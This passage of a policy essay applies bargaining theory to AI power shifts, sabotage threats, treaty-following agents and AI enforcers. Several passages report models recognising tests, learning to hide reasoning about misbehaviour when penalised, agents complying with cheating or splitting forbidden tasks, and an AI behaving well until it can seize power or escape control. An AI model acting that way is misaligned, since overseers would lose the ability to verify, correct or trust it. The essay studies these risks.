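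To prevent a fight, the rising state must offer its rival at least 5.6. It can hand over the whole of this year's unit. It can also promise a share of what comes later, but only part of that promise is believable. Next year it will be able to secure M₁(next) by fighting, so nobody will expect it to settle for less. The most it can credibly leave to its rival from then on is B − M₁(next), which is worth δ times as much today. Its best believable offer is therefore:

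1 + δ[B − M₁(next)]

The declining state fights if M₂(now) is larger than this. This year's unit and the discounted future together make up the whole stream, so 1 + δB equals B, and the condition for fighting becomes M₂(now) > B − δM₁(next). Rearranging this and subtracting M₁(now) from both sides gives Powell's condition:

δM₁(next) − M₁(now) > B − M₁(now) − M₂(now)

If the rising state's power grows by more than the bargaining surplus by next year, bargaining must fail.

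| Rising state's odds next year | What it could then secure | Its best believable offer now | Value of fighting now to its rival | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 7.12 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.40 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.68 | 5.6 | Barely |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | 4.96 | 5.6 | No |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 3.52 | 5.6 | No |

The deal breaks down once the rising state's chance of winning a war next year exceeds about 0.61. The rising state would gladly promise more, but its rival has no reason to believe the promise. Neither state is mistaken or bluffing in this example, so sharing more information would not save the deal.

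The result depends heavily on how much fighting destroys. If fighting destroyed more than 37.5 percent of the value, even a rise from 0.3 to certain victory would not meet the condition. If it destroyed only 5 percent, a rise to 0.4 would be enough. This matters for AI because a rival's options range from a cyberattack on a training run to nuclear war. A state would hardly start a nuclear war over a modest shift in power, but it might well try sabotage that destroyed little, if it did not expect the sabotage to escalate.

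Surprise can also shift power, because a state that holds back from striking first gives its rival the chance to do so. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fifth of the value in dispute and both states are very patient, they cannot keep the peace when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first. Two partners would face the same problem if each could disable the other's data centres, but only by moving first.

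### Slow shifts and costly balances

Powell's condition compares one year with the next, so it can miss a danger that builds gradually. Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war.

Suppose the rising state's odds of winning a war climb from 0.3 to 0.8 in three equal yearly steps. No single step is large enough to meet Powell's condition. But after three years, the rising state could get 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 by fighting, which is worth 0.9³ × 6.4 = 4.67 today. Even if the rising state gave away everything until then, its rival could expect at most 10 − 4.67 = 5.33 from peace. The rival can expect 5.6 from fighting now, so it fights.

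The speed of the rise still matters. If the same rise took six years or more, its discounted value would be too low to rule out a deal in this way, even if it ended in certain victory. But in the three-year case, meeting every month instead of every year would not make a deal possible, because the rising state would still have only three years of benefits to give away before it became strong.

Powell doubted that ordinary economic growth shifts military power fast enough to cause war in this way, although he acknowledged that realistic numbers for such simple models are very hard to find. His doubt applies less to a technology that could give one state a sudden advantage.

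A state may also attack when no shift in power is coming, because keeping the balance costs too much. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Two AI powers that had to spend ever more on computing power to keep up with each other could come to think the same way.

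### Patience can break a deal

In the earlier example of cheating, patience helped to enforce a deal because a state that cared about the future had more to lose by breaking its word. When power is about to shift, patience undermines a deal instead. If the rising state's odds will jump from 0.3 to 0.7, Powell's condition rules out a deal only when δ is above about 0.79. A less patient rival would take this year's generous offer because it would worry less about what followed.

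Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested this effect in a laboratory. One player proposed how to split a resource worth 1, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. If the offer was rejected, each player lost 0.2 and a lottery decided who took the whole resource in that round and every later one. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 afterwards. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue, with a probability of continuing of 0.3 for one group and 0.7 for the other. This probability served as the discount factor.

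In theory, responders should reject every first-round offer if δp₂ − p₁ is larger than c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the proposer's odds before and after the shift, and c is the loss from rejection. With δ at 0.7, the first expression is 0.19 and the second is 0.018, so no first-round offer should succeed. With δ at 0.3, the first expression is negative, and the proposer should offer 0.73 and have it accepted.

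Thirty-six people took part in each treatment, in three sessions of twelve. Each person played everyone else in their session once, then again in a second repetition. In the second repetition, responders rejected 51 percent of first-round offers when the game was likely to be short and 63 percent when it was likely to be long. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05 even on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. Over both repetitions, the rates were 53 and 58 percent, with a p-value of 0.24.

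The contrast was much clearer for generous offers. When proposers offered 0.7 or more in the second repetition, responders rejected 35 percent of offers in the short game and 61 percent in the long one (p < 0.01). Many proposers in the short game offered less than the theory recommends, which may explain why responders rejected so many of their offers. Even so, behavior was far from the theory's prediction that players would always accept the right offer in the short game and reject every offer in the long one. Tingley used the same power shift in both treatments, so the experiment provides evidence about patience but little about how large a shift people will tolerate.

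### When the thing being divided is a source of power

In Powell's main example, the rising state grows stronger for reasons outside the deal. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied deals that themselves shift power. A state that gains territory can use it to raise a larger army and then demand more. Fearon suggested that the same problem might arise when companies divide a market, since a firm with a larger share may do better in a price war, or when political parties negotiate an electoral system that will decide their future strength.

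In Fearon's model, state 1 proposes a division of territory in each round, and state 2 accepts it or fights. State 1's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the round before, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon proved that the two states still avoid war if this chance rises smoothly with state 1's territory, because state 1 can always find a demand small enough that state 2 would rather grant it than fight.

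Suppose a war would cost state 2 c = 2 units, δ is 0.9, and state 1's odds of winning equal its share of the territory. State 1 can then take an extra c(1 − δ)² = 0.02 of the territory in each round. If territory had no effect on power, it could take c(1 − δ) = 0.2 at once. Because losing territory also weakens state 2, it concedes only a tenth as much at a time, but it keeps conceding and in this example eventually has nothing left.

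The long-run outcome depends on how much extra territory improves a state's odds of winning a war. If the odds rise more than proportionally, the larger state gradually absorbs the smaller one. If they rise less than proportionally, concessions tend to lead to a stable and roughly equal division.

War becomes possible again when a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, as when it includes a mountain pass that protects the rest of the country. If the state asking for the pass already prefers war to its present share, and both states are patient, its rival may fight rather than give up the pass. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can be enough. Powell traced this to Fearon's treatment of war as a single fixed cost, which matters less as states become more patient. If war instead destroys a fraction f of all future benefits, the jump must be at least f/(1 − f) for war to be possible,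 or 25 percentage points when f is a fifth.

Some decisions about a shared AI resemble dividing territory, because a partner that gains from them enters the next negotiation in a stronger position. These decisions divide power, and they include how much computing power each partner may use, whose weapons laboratories the system may help, and whether it may improve one partner's private AI. Other decisions, such as whether the system should work first on cancer or on cheap energy, mostly divide benefits and leave the partners' relative strength much as it was.

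If better AI helps to build still better AI, one partner's advantage in AI may grow more than proportionally. The stronger partner could then take over the system through a series of demands, each too small for the weaker partner to fight over. This would be peaceful, but it would leave the weaker partner with no say in the objectives, which the bargain was supposed to prevent.

Partners can adjust their shares of computing power gradually because it can be divided into small amounts. Control over training shifts all at once, because a partner either can retrain the model alone or it can't. Voting rules also create sudden shifts in power. Where a simple majority decides, a partner that moves from 49 to 51 percent of the votes gains control of everything the majority may change.

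Powell thought rapid power shifts were easiest to explain, and best supported by evidence, in legislatures. He described work by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo on parties that are usually weak but happen to hold office. Such a party may make its policies hard to overturn, even if they work less well as a result, because it expects its opponents to return soon. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items, when they were politically weak. A temporary majority among an AI's principals would have a similar reason to build its preferences into the AI so deeply that later majorities could not remove them.

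This suggests that the partners should separate objectives that affect power from the rest. They could fix those objectives at the start or require unanimous consent to change them, while bargaining freely over medicine and energy. OpenSeek's roughly equal division of inference compute would partly accomplish this.

### General progress and the gap between rivals

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

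This progress is very fast, but it does not in itself shift power between rivals. Suppose two countries follow METR's trend six months apart. The leader's time horizon is then always about 3.2 times as long as the follower's, however capable both become. If power depended only on that ratio, neither side would have reason to expect its odds to change.

A given lead matters more when progress is fast. With one doubling a year, a six-month lead would make the leader's horizon only 1.4 times as long as its rival's. The ratio also changes quickly if the lead grows or shrinks. If horizons grew about tenfold a year, and the leader used its AI to speed up its own research and stretched its lead from six months to twelve, its horizon would go from about three times as long as its rival's to about ten times. A rival that saw this coming would have some reason to act before it happened.

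Nobody knows how to convert these ratios into odds of winning a war or a race. A model that can do ten times as much software work might give its owner a decisive military advantage or hardly any. But negotiators have less time than they are used to. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold over two years of talks.

### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

Uncertainty about the winner can make a deal more attractive. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the research group Forethought considers a race in which either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. The two countries could agree beforehand to take 5,000 each.

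Forethought assumes that each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls and values r units at log₁₀(r), so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner's 10,000 units are then worth 4 to it, and the loser's single unit is worth 0. At even odds, the race has an expected value of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both countries should much prefer a guaranteed 5,000.

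The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to make it indifferent to racing. It shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Guaranteed units as good as racing, for the leader | For the other side | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

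A leader would accept an even split until its chance of winning the race reached about 92 percent. Beyond that, both sides would still do better with some deal than by racing, but only on the leader's terms.

Forethought concludes that both sides should make a deal early. If the odds are even today and everyone expects news that will move them to 90 percent for one side or the other, waiting reduces the surplus from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side the news favors. A country that is already ahead may want to hold out for an even better position, but its rival can offer it a larger share to settle now, since an early deal leaves more to divide.

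Most of these gains come from the assumption about what the countries value. If they cared equally about every unit, an even chance of 10,000 would be worth about 5,000 to each, and sharing would gain them nothing unless the race was costly or dangerous. If they valued r units at the square root of r, the surplus at even odds would be about 4,900. Forethought's assumption may well fit a government that mainly wants security and comfort for its people, since its first few thousand units would meet most of its needs, but it may not fit a government that wants to spread its ideology as far as possible.

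The deal is harder to keep than to agree to, which is an extreme case of Powell's commitment problem. Both countries are willing to sign an even split because neither knows which of them will win. That uncertainty will disappear, and once one country knows that it can win, honouring the split means giving up 5,000 units, so it has a strong reason to break the deal.

Forethought suggests several ways to reduce this difficulty. The two countries could grow in step, watching each other closely enough that neither could gain a decisive lead by cheating once. They could make a twenty-year deal and renegotiate near its end, although each might then race to be stronger when talks reopened. They could also have AI systems enforce the terms, if they could trust those systems. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

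### Bargaining over the shift itself

Another reply to Powell is that a rising state can give up some of its power, such as weapons, if its growth would otherwise provoke a war. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) models states that divide both territory and the military resources that determine their odds of winning. By handing over some of those resources now, the rising state prevents itself from demanding too much later. Chadefaux proved that war never occurs in this model, however large or rapid the expected shift in power.

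In the earlier example, the rising state expected its odds to go from 0.3 to 0.7, and its rival preferred to attack. Suppose the rising state gives up enough strength to hold next year's odds at 0.6. Its rival can now accept a deal worth 5.6, which leaves the rising state with 4.4. The rising state would get only 2.4 if they fought today, so it is much better off giving up part of its rise.

States have made deals to limit shifts in military power. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets. The United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones, though it had been building a navy that Britain could not hope to match for long. In 1951, France, West Germany and four other countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community, which put two industries essential for war under a common authority, so West Germany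 could grow richer without France fearing that it was secretly rearming.

AI is unusually well suited to this remedy in one way, because a leader can give its rival a copy of its best model far more easily than most states could transfer half a navy. Computing power is also a physical resource that a leader can share or limit.

But Chadefaux identified several exceptions, most of which could apply to AI. States cannot easily hand over experience or know-how, and a lab that gave away its current model would still employ the people most likely to build the next one. Some capabilities, like a first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided, so a state may have to give up either too much or too little. Bargaining can also fail if the rising state is less patient than the declining one, because it then values its future gains too little to make large concessions now.

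Chadefaux also considered resources that provide both benefits and power. He suggested that China might refuse to slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours. The problem is worse with AI because the same models that would serve armies would also cure diseases, a point Goldstein and Salib made in arguing against AI disarmament.

The negotiators may also have private reasons to refuse. Powell describes a faction that controls a government and must share the country's gains with its domestic rivals. Suppose it gets 80 percent of those gains while in office and 20 percent out of office. Its chance of staying in power is 50 percent if it settles a dispute peacefully and 80 percent if it wins a war. The country would have an 80 percent chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the value.

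The other state would concede up to 0.84 of the total to avoid fighting, while war would bring the country only 0.64 on average. But the faction expects 0.42 for itself from that settlement and about 0.44 from war, so it chooses war. The head of a national AI programme or a leading company could be similarly tempted to reject a merger with a foreign rival if it would probably end their career.

### Deterring a breakaway

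Rivals might also prevent a dangerous shift by threatening to sabotage it, since a state gains nothing from a bid for dominance that it expects to fail. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would attack any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, perhaps first by disrupting its training runs and, if that failed, by striking its data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

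This would help with Powell's problem, because a state that cannot complete its rise has no future power to exploit. Forethought compares the idea to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union would remain vulnerable to each other. A state whose AI projects were open to attack would need a much larger lead before it could safely break a deal.

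The threat works only against projects that a rival can find, and Forethought warns that a country might build the decisive technology in secret. Sabotage is also hard to time, because a state that waits for clear evidence may act too late but may attack a harmless project if it acts on weak evidence. The less a state would lose by sabotaging a rival's project, the more believable its threat is. But as the earlier arithmetic showed, a smaller shift in power is then enough to make an attack worthwhile.

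Security scholars disagree about how serious the danger is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and the think tank RAND, contains five papers. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She argues that faster and more visible progress could stabilise relations, and that advanced AI might help governments predict how a crisis would develop.

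Miles Brundage sees speed itself as a danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. He wants common standards, outside checks on whether companies and countries meet them, and rewards and penalties that make compliance worthwhile.

Kreps is right that uncertainty causes miscalculation, but Powell's work gives a reason to doubt that clarity would be enough to prevent war. He points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. If states could see each other's AI programmes clearly, they would fight fewer wars over imaginary threats, but they would also see a real power shift coming and might attack because of it.

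James Fearon, whose bargaining models appear throughout this debate, doubts that AI will produce a shift of that size between nuclear powers. A country with far better AI would still risk losing its cities if it invaded a nuclear-armed rival. To remove that risk, it would need to destroy or block almost all of the rival's weapons in an attack it could never fully rehearse. The rival could hide weapons, use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs across the border. Fearon therefore sees no case for panic or preventive attack. He worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and spread distrust within societies.

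If he is right, open war would still be so destructive that even a large lead in AI would not make attacking worthwhile. Leaders might not believe him, though. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. He suggests that states could discourage attacks by protecting their AI facilities, threatening retaliation, or offering rivals transparency and shared technology. Retaliation is the least reliable of these, since the victim of a covert cyberattack may not know whom to punish.

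The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for advanced AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian systems are so similar and closely connected that inspectors would have to see many secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. This would make it easier to bargain over power in the way Chadefaux describes, because each side could see more of what the other had given up.

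Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons applies less to partners in a shared AI than to states in general. A nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion, but its owner could hardly threaten to use it if a partner quietly retrained the system or took more than its share of computing power. Most of those who might want a say in the system's objectives, including every company, have no nuclear weapons.

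## When the AI itself enforces the bargain

A state that shared an AI with a rival would be safer if the AI resisted secret retraining or punished whichever state tried it. States have no outside enforcer for their agreements. If an AI could fill that role, rising states could make promises that others had reason to believe, and shifts in power would be much less dangerous.

### Why treaties have never had their own police

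The founders of the United Nations tried to create an enforcer in 1945. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, member states are to make armed forces available to the Security Council through special agreements. The great powers could not agree on the size of the force or what each should contribute, and no state has ever signed such an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over nuclear energy, with penalties that no state could veto. The Soviet Union refused because the United States and its allies could have outvoted it.

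A force strong enough to coerce a great power would have to get its soldiers, money and orders from states, and a state that expects to be in the minority would be helping to arm its opponents. The veto in the Security Council avoids this danger by exempting the five permanent members from enforcement, but their promises matter most in a bargain over powerful AI. The American states handed their military power to a federal government in 1789, but they had recently fought a war on the same side and none of them was a great power.

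Treaties drafted with AI in mind still rely on states for enforcement. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes its draft agreement against building superintelligence. The draft provides for sanctions against a state that tries to build it and, if other methods fail, for narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. The violator's rivals would carry out these operations.

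An AI enforcer might avoid this difficulty because it would have no nationality, and its designers could in principle give it rules that it would keep following after they changed their minds.

### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes the least ambitious design, which uses no force. States would use AI agents that obey their government except where obeying would breach a named treaty. The designers would give each agent the treaty's text, along with any rulings or guidance that the parties accept. Before adopting a goal or taking a step, the agent would look for provisions it might breach, compare plausible readings of them and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse if the risk were higher than the parties allow.

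Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about AI agents that are loyal but lawless. Governments already find it hard to make their own staff respect treaties, but officials may have scruples, talk to journalists or fear prosecution. An AI agent might have none of these restraints. In experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Even an honest government would then struggle to convince its partners of its good faith, because they could not tell whether it had ordered a violation or its agents had committed one to please it.

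An agent can consult a very long document, so the treaty could cover individual military bases, data centres or undersea cables, and give each state different duties. Such a text could set the limits in a shared AI's objectives, and the system would carry out each principal's instructions only within those limits.

The other parties would have to check that a state's agents follow the treaty, and Maas and Olasunkanmi offer several partial methods. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre runs an approved model and that nobody has altered its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They could compare the centre's energy use with the reasoning its agents have recorded. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server that audits their legal judgments at random. These checks would miss an unrestricted model in a hidden data centre, although large data centres are hard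 to hide.

If an agent works as intended, it prevents the breach. If it breaches the treaty anyway, its government would be responsible under Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal, and the other parties could impose sanctions or suspend their own obligations. Those parties would be relying on their own threats again, and could respond only to breaches they noticed. A state would soon notice if promised technology didn't arrive, but it might never learn who was behind a cyberattack, and it could take a long time to discover that a rival's agents were automating AI research on a closed government network.

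A group of agents could still break the treaty by dividing a forbidden task so that each judged its own part lawful. A government could also try to corrupt the evidence that agents use to interpret the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. The parties could reduce this danger by restricting agents to an authenticated set of documents. Human officials could also break the treaty, though this would matter less as AI agents took over more of a state's work.

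### Systems that punish their owners

A government could also bind itself by giving an AI system the power to impose penalties that the government cannot call off. Forethought describes two versions. In one, the system retaliates if the other side cheats, even when retaliation no longer serves any purpose. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand was a crude example, meant to ensure a nuclear counterattack if a first strike killed the country's leaders. An AI system could be much more discriminating and impose a small penalty for a small violation. In the other version, the system damages its own country if the government breaks the deal.

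The earlier example of a power shift shows how large the penalty would need to be. The rising state's chance of winning a war was about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, which would let it secure 5.6 of the 10 units at stake. Suppose it promised to settle for 4 permanently. Next year it could gain 1.6 by going to war, so a system certain to destroy more than 1.6 of its units would keep it to its promise. If the system had only an even chance of working, it would need to destroy more than 3.2.

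Each side would inspect the other's system. But Forethought points out that this only moves the problem back a step, because it may be hard to confirm that a rival's system would punish its owner. The system would sit on its owner's territory, where the owner would have many chances to tamper with it.

Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that outsiders can understand an automatic device if it is simple enough, but a simple device can't represent a complicated agreement. For example, a sensor can detect a nuclear explosion, but not that a partner has made a shared AI slightly less attentive to the other partner's interests. Simple devices also make mistakes. Unusual weather has set off false alarms in nuclear warning systems, and people prevented a disaster because they still had time to doubt the alarm. They couldn't have done so if the response had been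 a penalty that nobody could call off.

### A jointly built enforcer

In the most ambitious design, both sides build a third party to enforce their deal. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military, controlled by AI systems and strong enough to deter either country from breaking the deal. Both countries would contribute forces and agree on the rules, and their engineers would watch each other throughout construction. The military would use force against whichever country broke the deal.

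Leskelä considers a milder version for bargains between AI systems. A jointly built arbitrator would check whether each party meant to keep its commitments but would not punish anyone. If several equally capable parties built it, none could easily bias it in secret. But the arbitrator might need far more computing power than the systems it judged, and that power would have to grow as they did. Even a large advantage in computing power might not be enough to work out what a system intends. Biologists, for example, have mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny roundworm and still can't fully explain its behaviour.

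An enforcer with an army would also be worth capturing. Suppose that military strengths add together and the stronger side wins, and that A has a strength of 60 and B has 40. To protect B, the enforcer needs a strength of more than 20, so that together they are stronger than A. But an enforcer that strong would also let B defeat A if B secretly gained control of it. If A captured it, B would lose its protection and face a stronger opponent.

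Forethought recognises that the fight to capture a human world police force would be the highest-stakes contest in politics. It suggests that AI could greatly reduce this problem, because the two sides would design the enforcer's motives together and could, in principle, make them tamper-proof and easy to verify. A government can influence soldiers and officials through their families, careers and countries, which an AI system need not have. But if someone did alter the AI, every copy could change sides at once, whereas a conspirator in a human army has to persuade many people to join.

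Partners could make the enforcer less worth capturing by giving it narrower powers. If it could only switch off data centres that broke the agreement, a state that captured it could cripple its rival's AI but could not use it to occupy territory. Partners could also merge the functions that each side might otherwise use against the other, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. OpenSeek would partly merge AI research.

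### A possible end to the Thucydides trap

The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens' growing power and Sparta's fear of it. Political scientists therefore use the term "Thucydides trap" for the danger of war between a rising state and an established one. In the most hopeful case, AI enforcement could end such wars.

The argument is that an AI system could perhaps solve Powell's commitment problem by guaranteeing that it will follow the same rules for centuries, which no human institution can do. If two states gave such a system control of their weapons, the declining state would no longer need to fight before it grew weaker. Both could save most of what they spend on arms, and they could hold a lottery for anything they could not divide, with odds that reflected their strength.

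People who find this persuasive expect small agreements to lead to larger ones. They think a state with an acceptable settlement would rather secure it than leave it open to challenge. They also think leaders would come to trust the system, because by then AI would already be running much of their armed forces and economies.

In the earlier example, the declining state needed 5.6 units to refrain from attacking, but the rising state's best believable offer was 4.96. With a reliable enforcer, the rising state could promise anything up to 7.6. But the enforcer would have to be ready in time. If it took a year to build, the rising state would have to promise to submit to it next year, when that state could already secure 5.6 by fighting. Its rival would have no more reason to believe this promise than the original one. The two states would have to build the enforcer while neither expected to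 pull far ahead, or bind themselves in some other way while they built it.

Faster progress in AI makes this harder because it increases the need for an enforcer but leaves less time to build and test one. A state could also respond to higher stakes by attacking sooner instead of negotiating. It is unclear whether AI will improve enforcement before it destabilises the balance of power.

The settlement might also be very unfair even if it prevented war, because it would reflect how power was distributed when the parties signed it. If the AI systems were loyal to a few political leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could make a secure peace with each other at everyone else's expense.

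### What inspectors can and cannot see

Each of these designs requires a state to trust an AI that its rival operates or helped to build. The state can't read the AI's real objectives as it would the terms of a treaty, and can only infer them from the AI's design, training and behaviour. For about two decades American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. *If you can't trust, then verify* gives this as evidence that a treaty can survive without trust, and asks whether inspectors could check computers in the same way.

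If two partners approve a model, inspectors could probably check whether the approved file matches the one in use. A match shows that nobody has replaced the model, but not what it will do in untested situations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the report behind MIRI's draft treaty, concedes that no one can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice or how it will act outside its training. Evidence from 2026 indicates that developers can test a model's behaviour extensively but cannot reliably establish its aims, partly because newer models more often recognise when they are being tested.

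Reading a model's reasoning is of limited help. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe experiments in which models explained the correct method for identifying a rule of international law and gave a plausible answer, but further questioning showed that they had not used that method. In other experiments, developers penalised models for openly reasoning about misbehaviour, and the models learned to leave that reasoning out. A government could therefore receive a convincing legal justification that had little to do with why its agent acted.

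Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that people can't read a judge's mind either. People assess judges partly by whether their decisions are consistent and free of improper influence, and treaty partners could test an agent on many cases until both accepted its answers. This standard is reasonable for ordinary disputes, but it protects less well against an AI that behaves well until it can seize power, because testers cannot safely give it that opportunity.

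Defenders of AI enforcement have a better reply, that verification only has to be good enough to make the deal preferable to no deal. In the earlier example, two equal rivals would each receive 50 units with a deal and 20 without one. Suppose that, with probability q, the enforcer secretly serves the other side and leaves a state with nothing. The deal is then worth 50(1 − q) to that state, which is more than 20 as long as q is below 60 percent. A state desperate to avoid a race could therefore rationally accept an enforcer it trusted only moderately.

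The answer changes if a faulty enforcer could do more damage than a failed negotiation. Suppose the AI might escape everyone's control, which a state counts as a loss of 100 units. The state should then accept only if the probability of failure is below 20 percent. That probability also depends on what the rival does. A government that expects its rival to accept a 50 percent risk has a strong reason to secretly make the system loyal to itself.

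States can also wait while researchers improve the methods of checking. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, a proposal from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, as an arms control deal that would give the United States and China time to develop confidence in their systems. States would sensibly use ordinary monitoring first and give an AI power over them only if they later had good reason to trust it. Even the first step is controversial. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries to limit their talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid negotiations like those over arms control.

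### Commitments that make conflict worse

Even a perfectly reliable way to make commitments could cause conflict, because states can use it for demands and threats as well as for promises. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something they both want. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that the demands are incompatible.

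The size of this risk depends on the incentives. Suppose two states are dividing 100 units and each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to lock in a demand for 60.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50 each | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| A locks in 60 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | 20 each |

If each state expects the other to lock in its demand with a probability of one third, neither can do better by changing its own choice. Talks then fail one time in nine, and each state gets 46.7 units on average instead of the 50 it would get if neither could commit. A state that can prove it committed first gets 60, so both have a reason to rush. They may fix their demands before they understand what the AI can do or what the other side will accept.

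A conditional commitment may not solve this problem. A state could commit to demanding 60 unless it saw that the other had already made an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a rival could exploit this flexibility by demanding more, so each state might still prefer an unconditional commitment.

Its preferred remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, they could keep their original demands but agree that if those demands clashed, they would seek a less destructive outcome than the one they had threatened. They wouldn't need to agree on what was fair. The remedy could backfire if the parties demanded more because they expected conflict to be milder, so each would want assurance that the others' demands would stay the same.

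Leskelä is less worried that commitment will mainly help people who make threats. Proving that a complicated commitment is genuine often takes the other side's cooperation, which the target of a threat can refuse. A kidnapper, for example, could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable promise to kill the hostages. But she makes an exception for simple devices, which are well suited to destructive threats. This counts against the systems that punish automatically, because a simple device, though easier for a rival to verify, may be better at threatening than at upholding a detailed agreement.

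### Who decides what the terms mean

A treaty cannot cover every situation, and the objectives of a shared AI would contain especially vague terms. Two partners might agree that the AI should benefit both their peoples and then disagree about whether a new drug, a weapon or a cut in employment did so. Government lawyers often look for a defensible reading that favours their government. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states to want the same from their AI agents, so two agents could follow the same text and behave differently.

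They suggest that the parties could create a tribunal of human judges. It could rule on hypothetical disputes as well as actual ones, so that agents had precedents to follow before a problem arose. But the tribunal's rulings might gradually depart from what the states intended, and so might the agents that follow them.

States already face this danger when they give authority to international organisations. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues study it in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006) using principal-agent theory, which examines how principals control the agents who act for them. They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back. An agent may do less work than its principals want or push policy towards its own preferences. Principals respond by choosing the agent carefully, monitoring it and punishing it when necessary.

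Hawkins and colleagues conclude that controlling an international organisation is not inherently harder than controlling a domestic one. They also distinguish the freedom that principals give an agent from the freedom it has in practice. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but constant pressure from the United States and other members of the Security Council left them little independence. A jointly built AI enforcer could also lack independence if one partner supplied most of its computing power.

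Vague instructions can make agents harder to control. Heldt and colleagues, in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022), compared sixteen UN institutions and found two combinations of conditions under which staff acted against their principals' wishes. Both included staffing rules that favoured the institution. The first also involved extensive authority and a vague mandate, and the second wide access to outside parties. An AI that enforced a broad agreement on objectives would have extensive authority and a vague mandate from the start. If it also had a say in training its successors, it would have something like favourable staffing rules.

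The European Court of Justice is the best-known example of a court going further than many of its founders expected. Six states gave it the task of interpreting the treaty that created the European Economic Community in 1957. A Dutch importer complained that a customs duty on a chemical from West Germany had risen from 3 to 8 percent. Three of the six governments argued that private parties could not rely on the treaty provision in their own country's courts. In 1963 the Court ruled that they could. A year later, in a case about an Italian electricity bill, it held that Community law took priority over national law, although the treaty did not say so.

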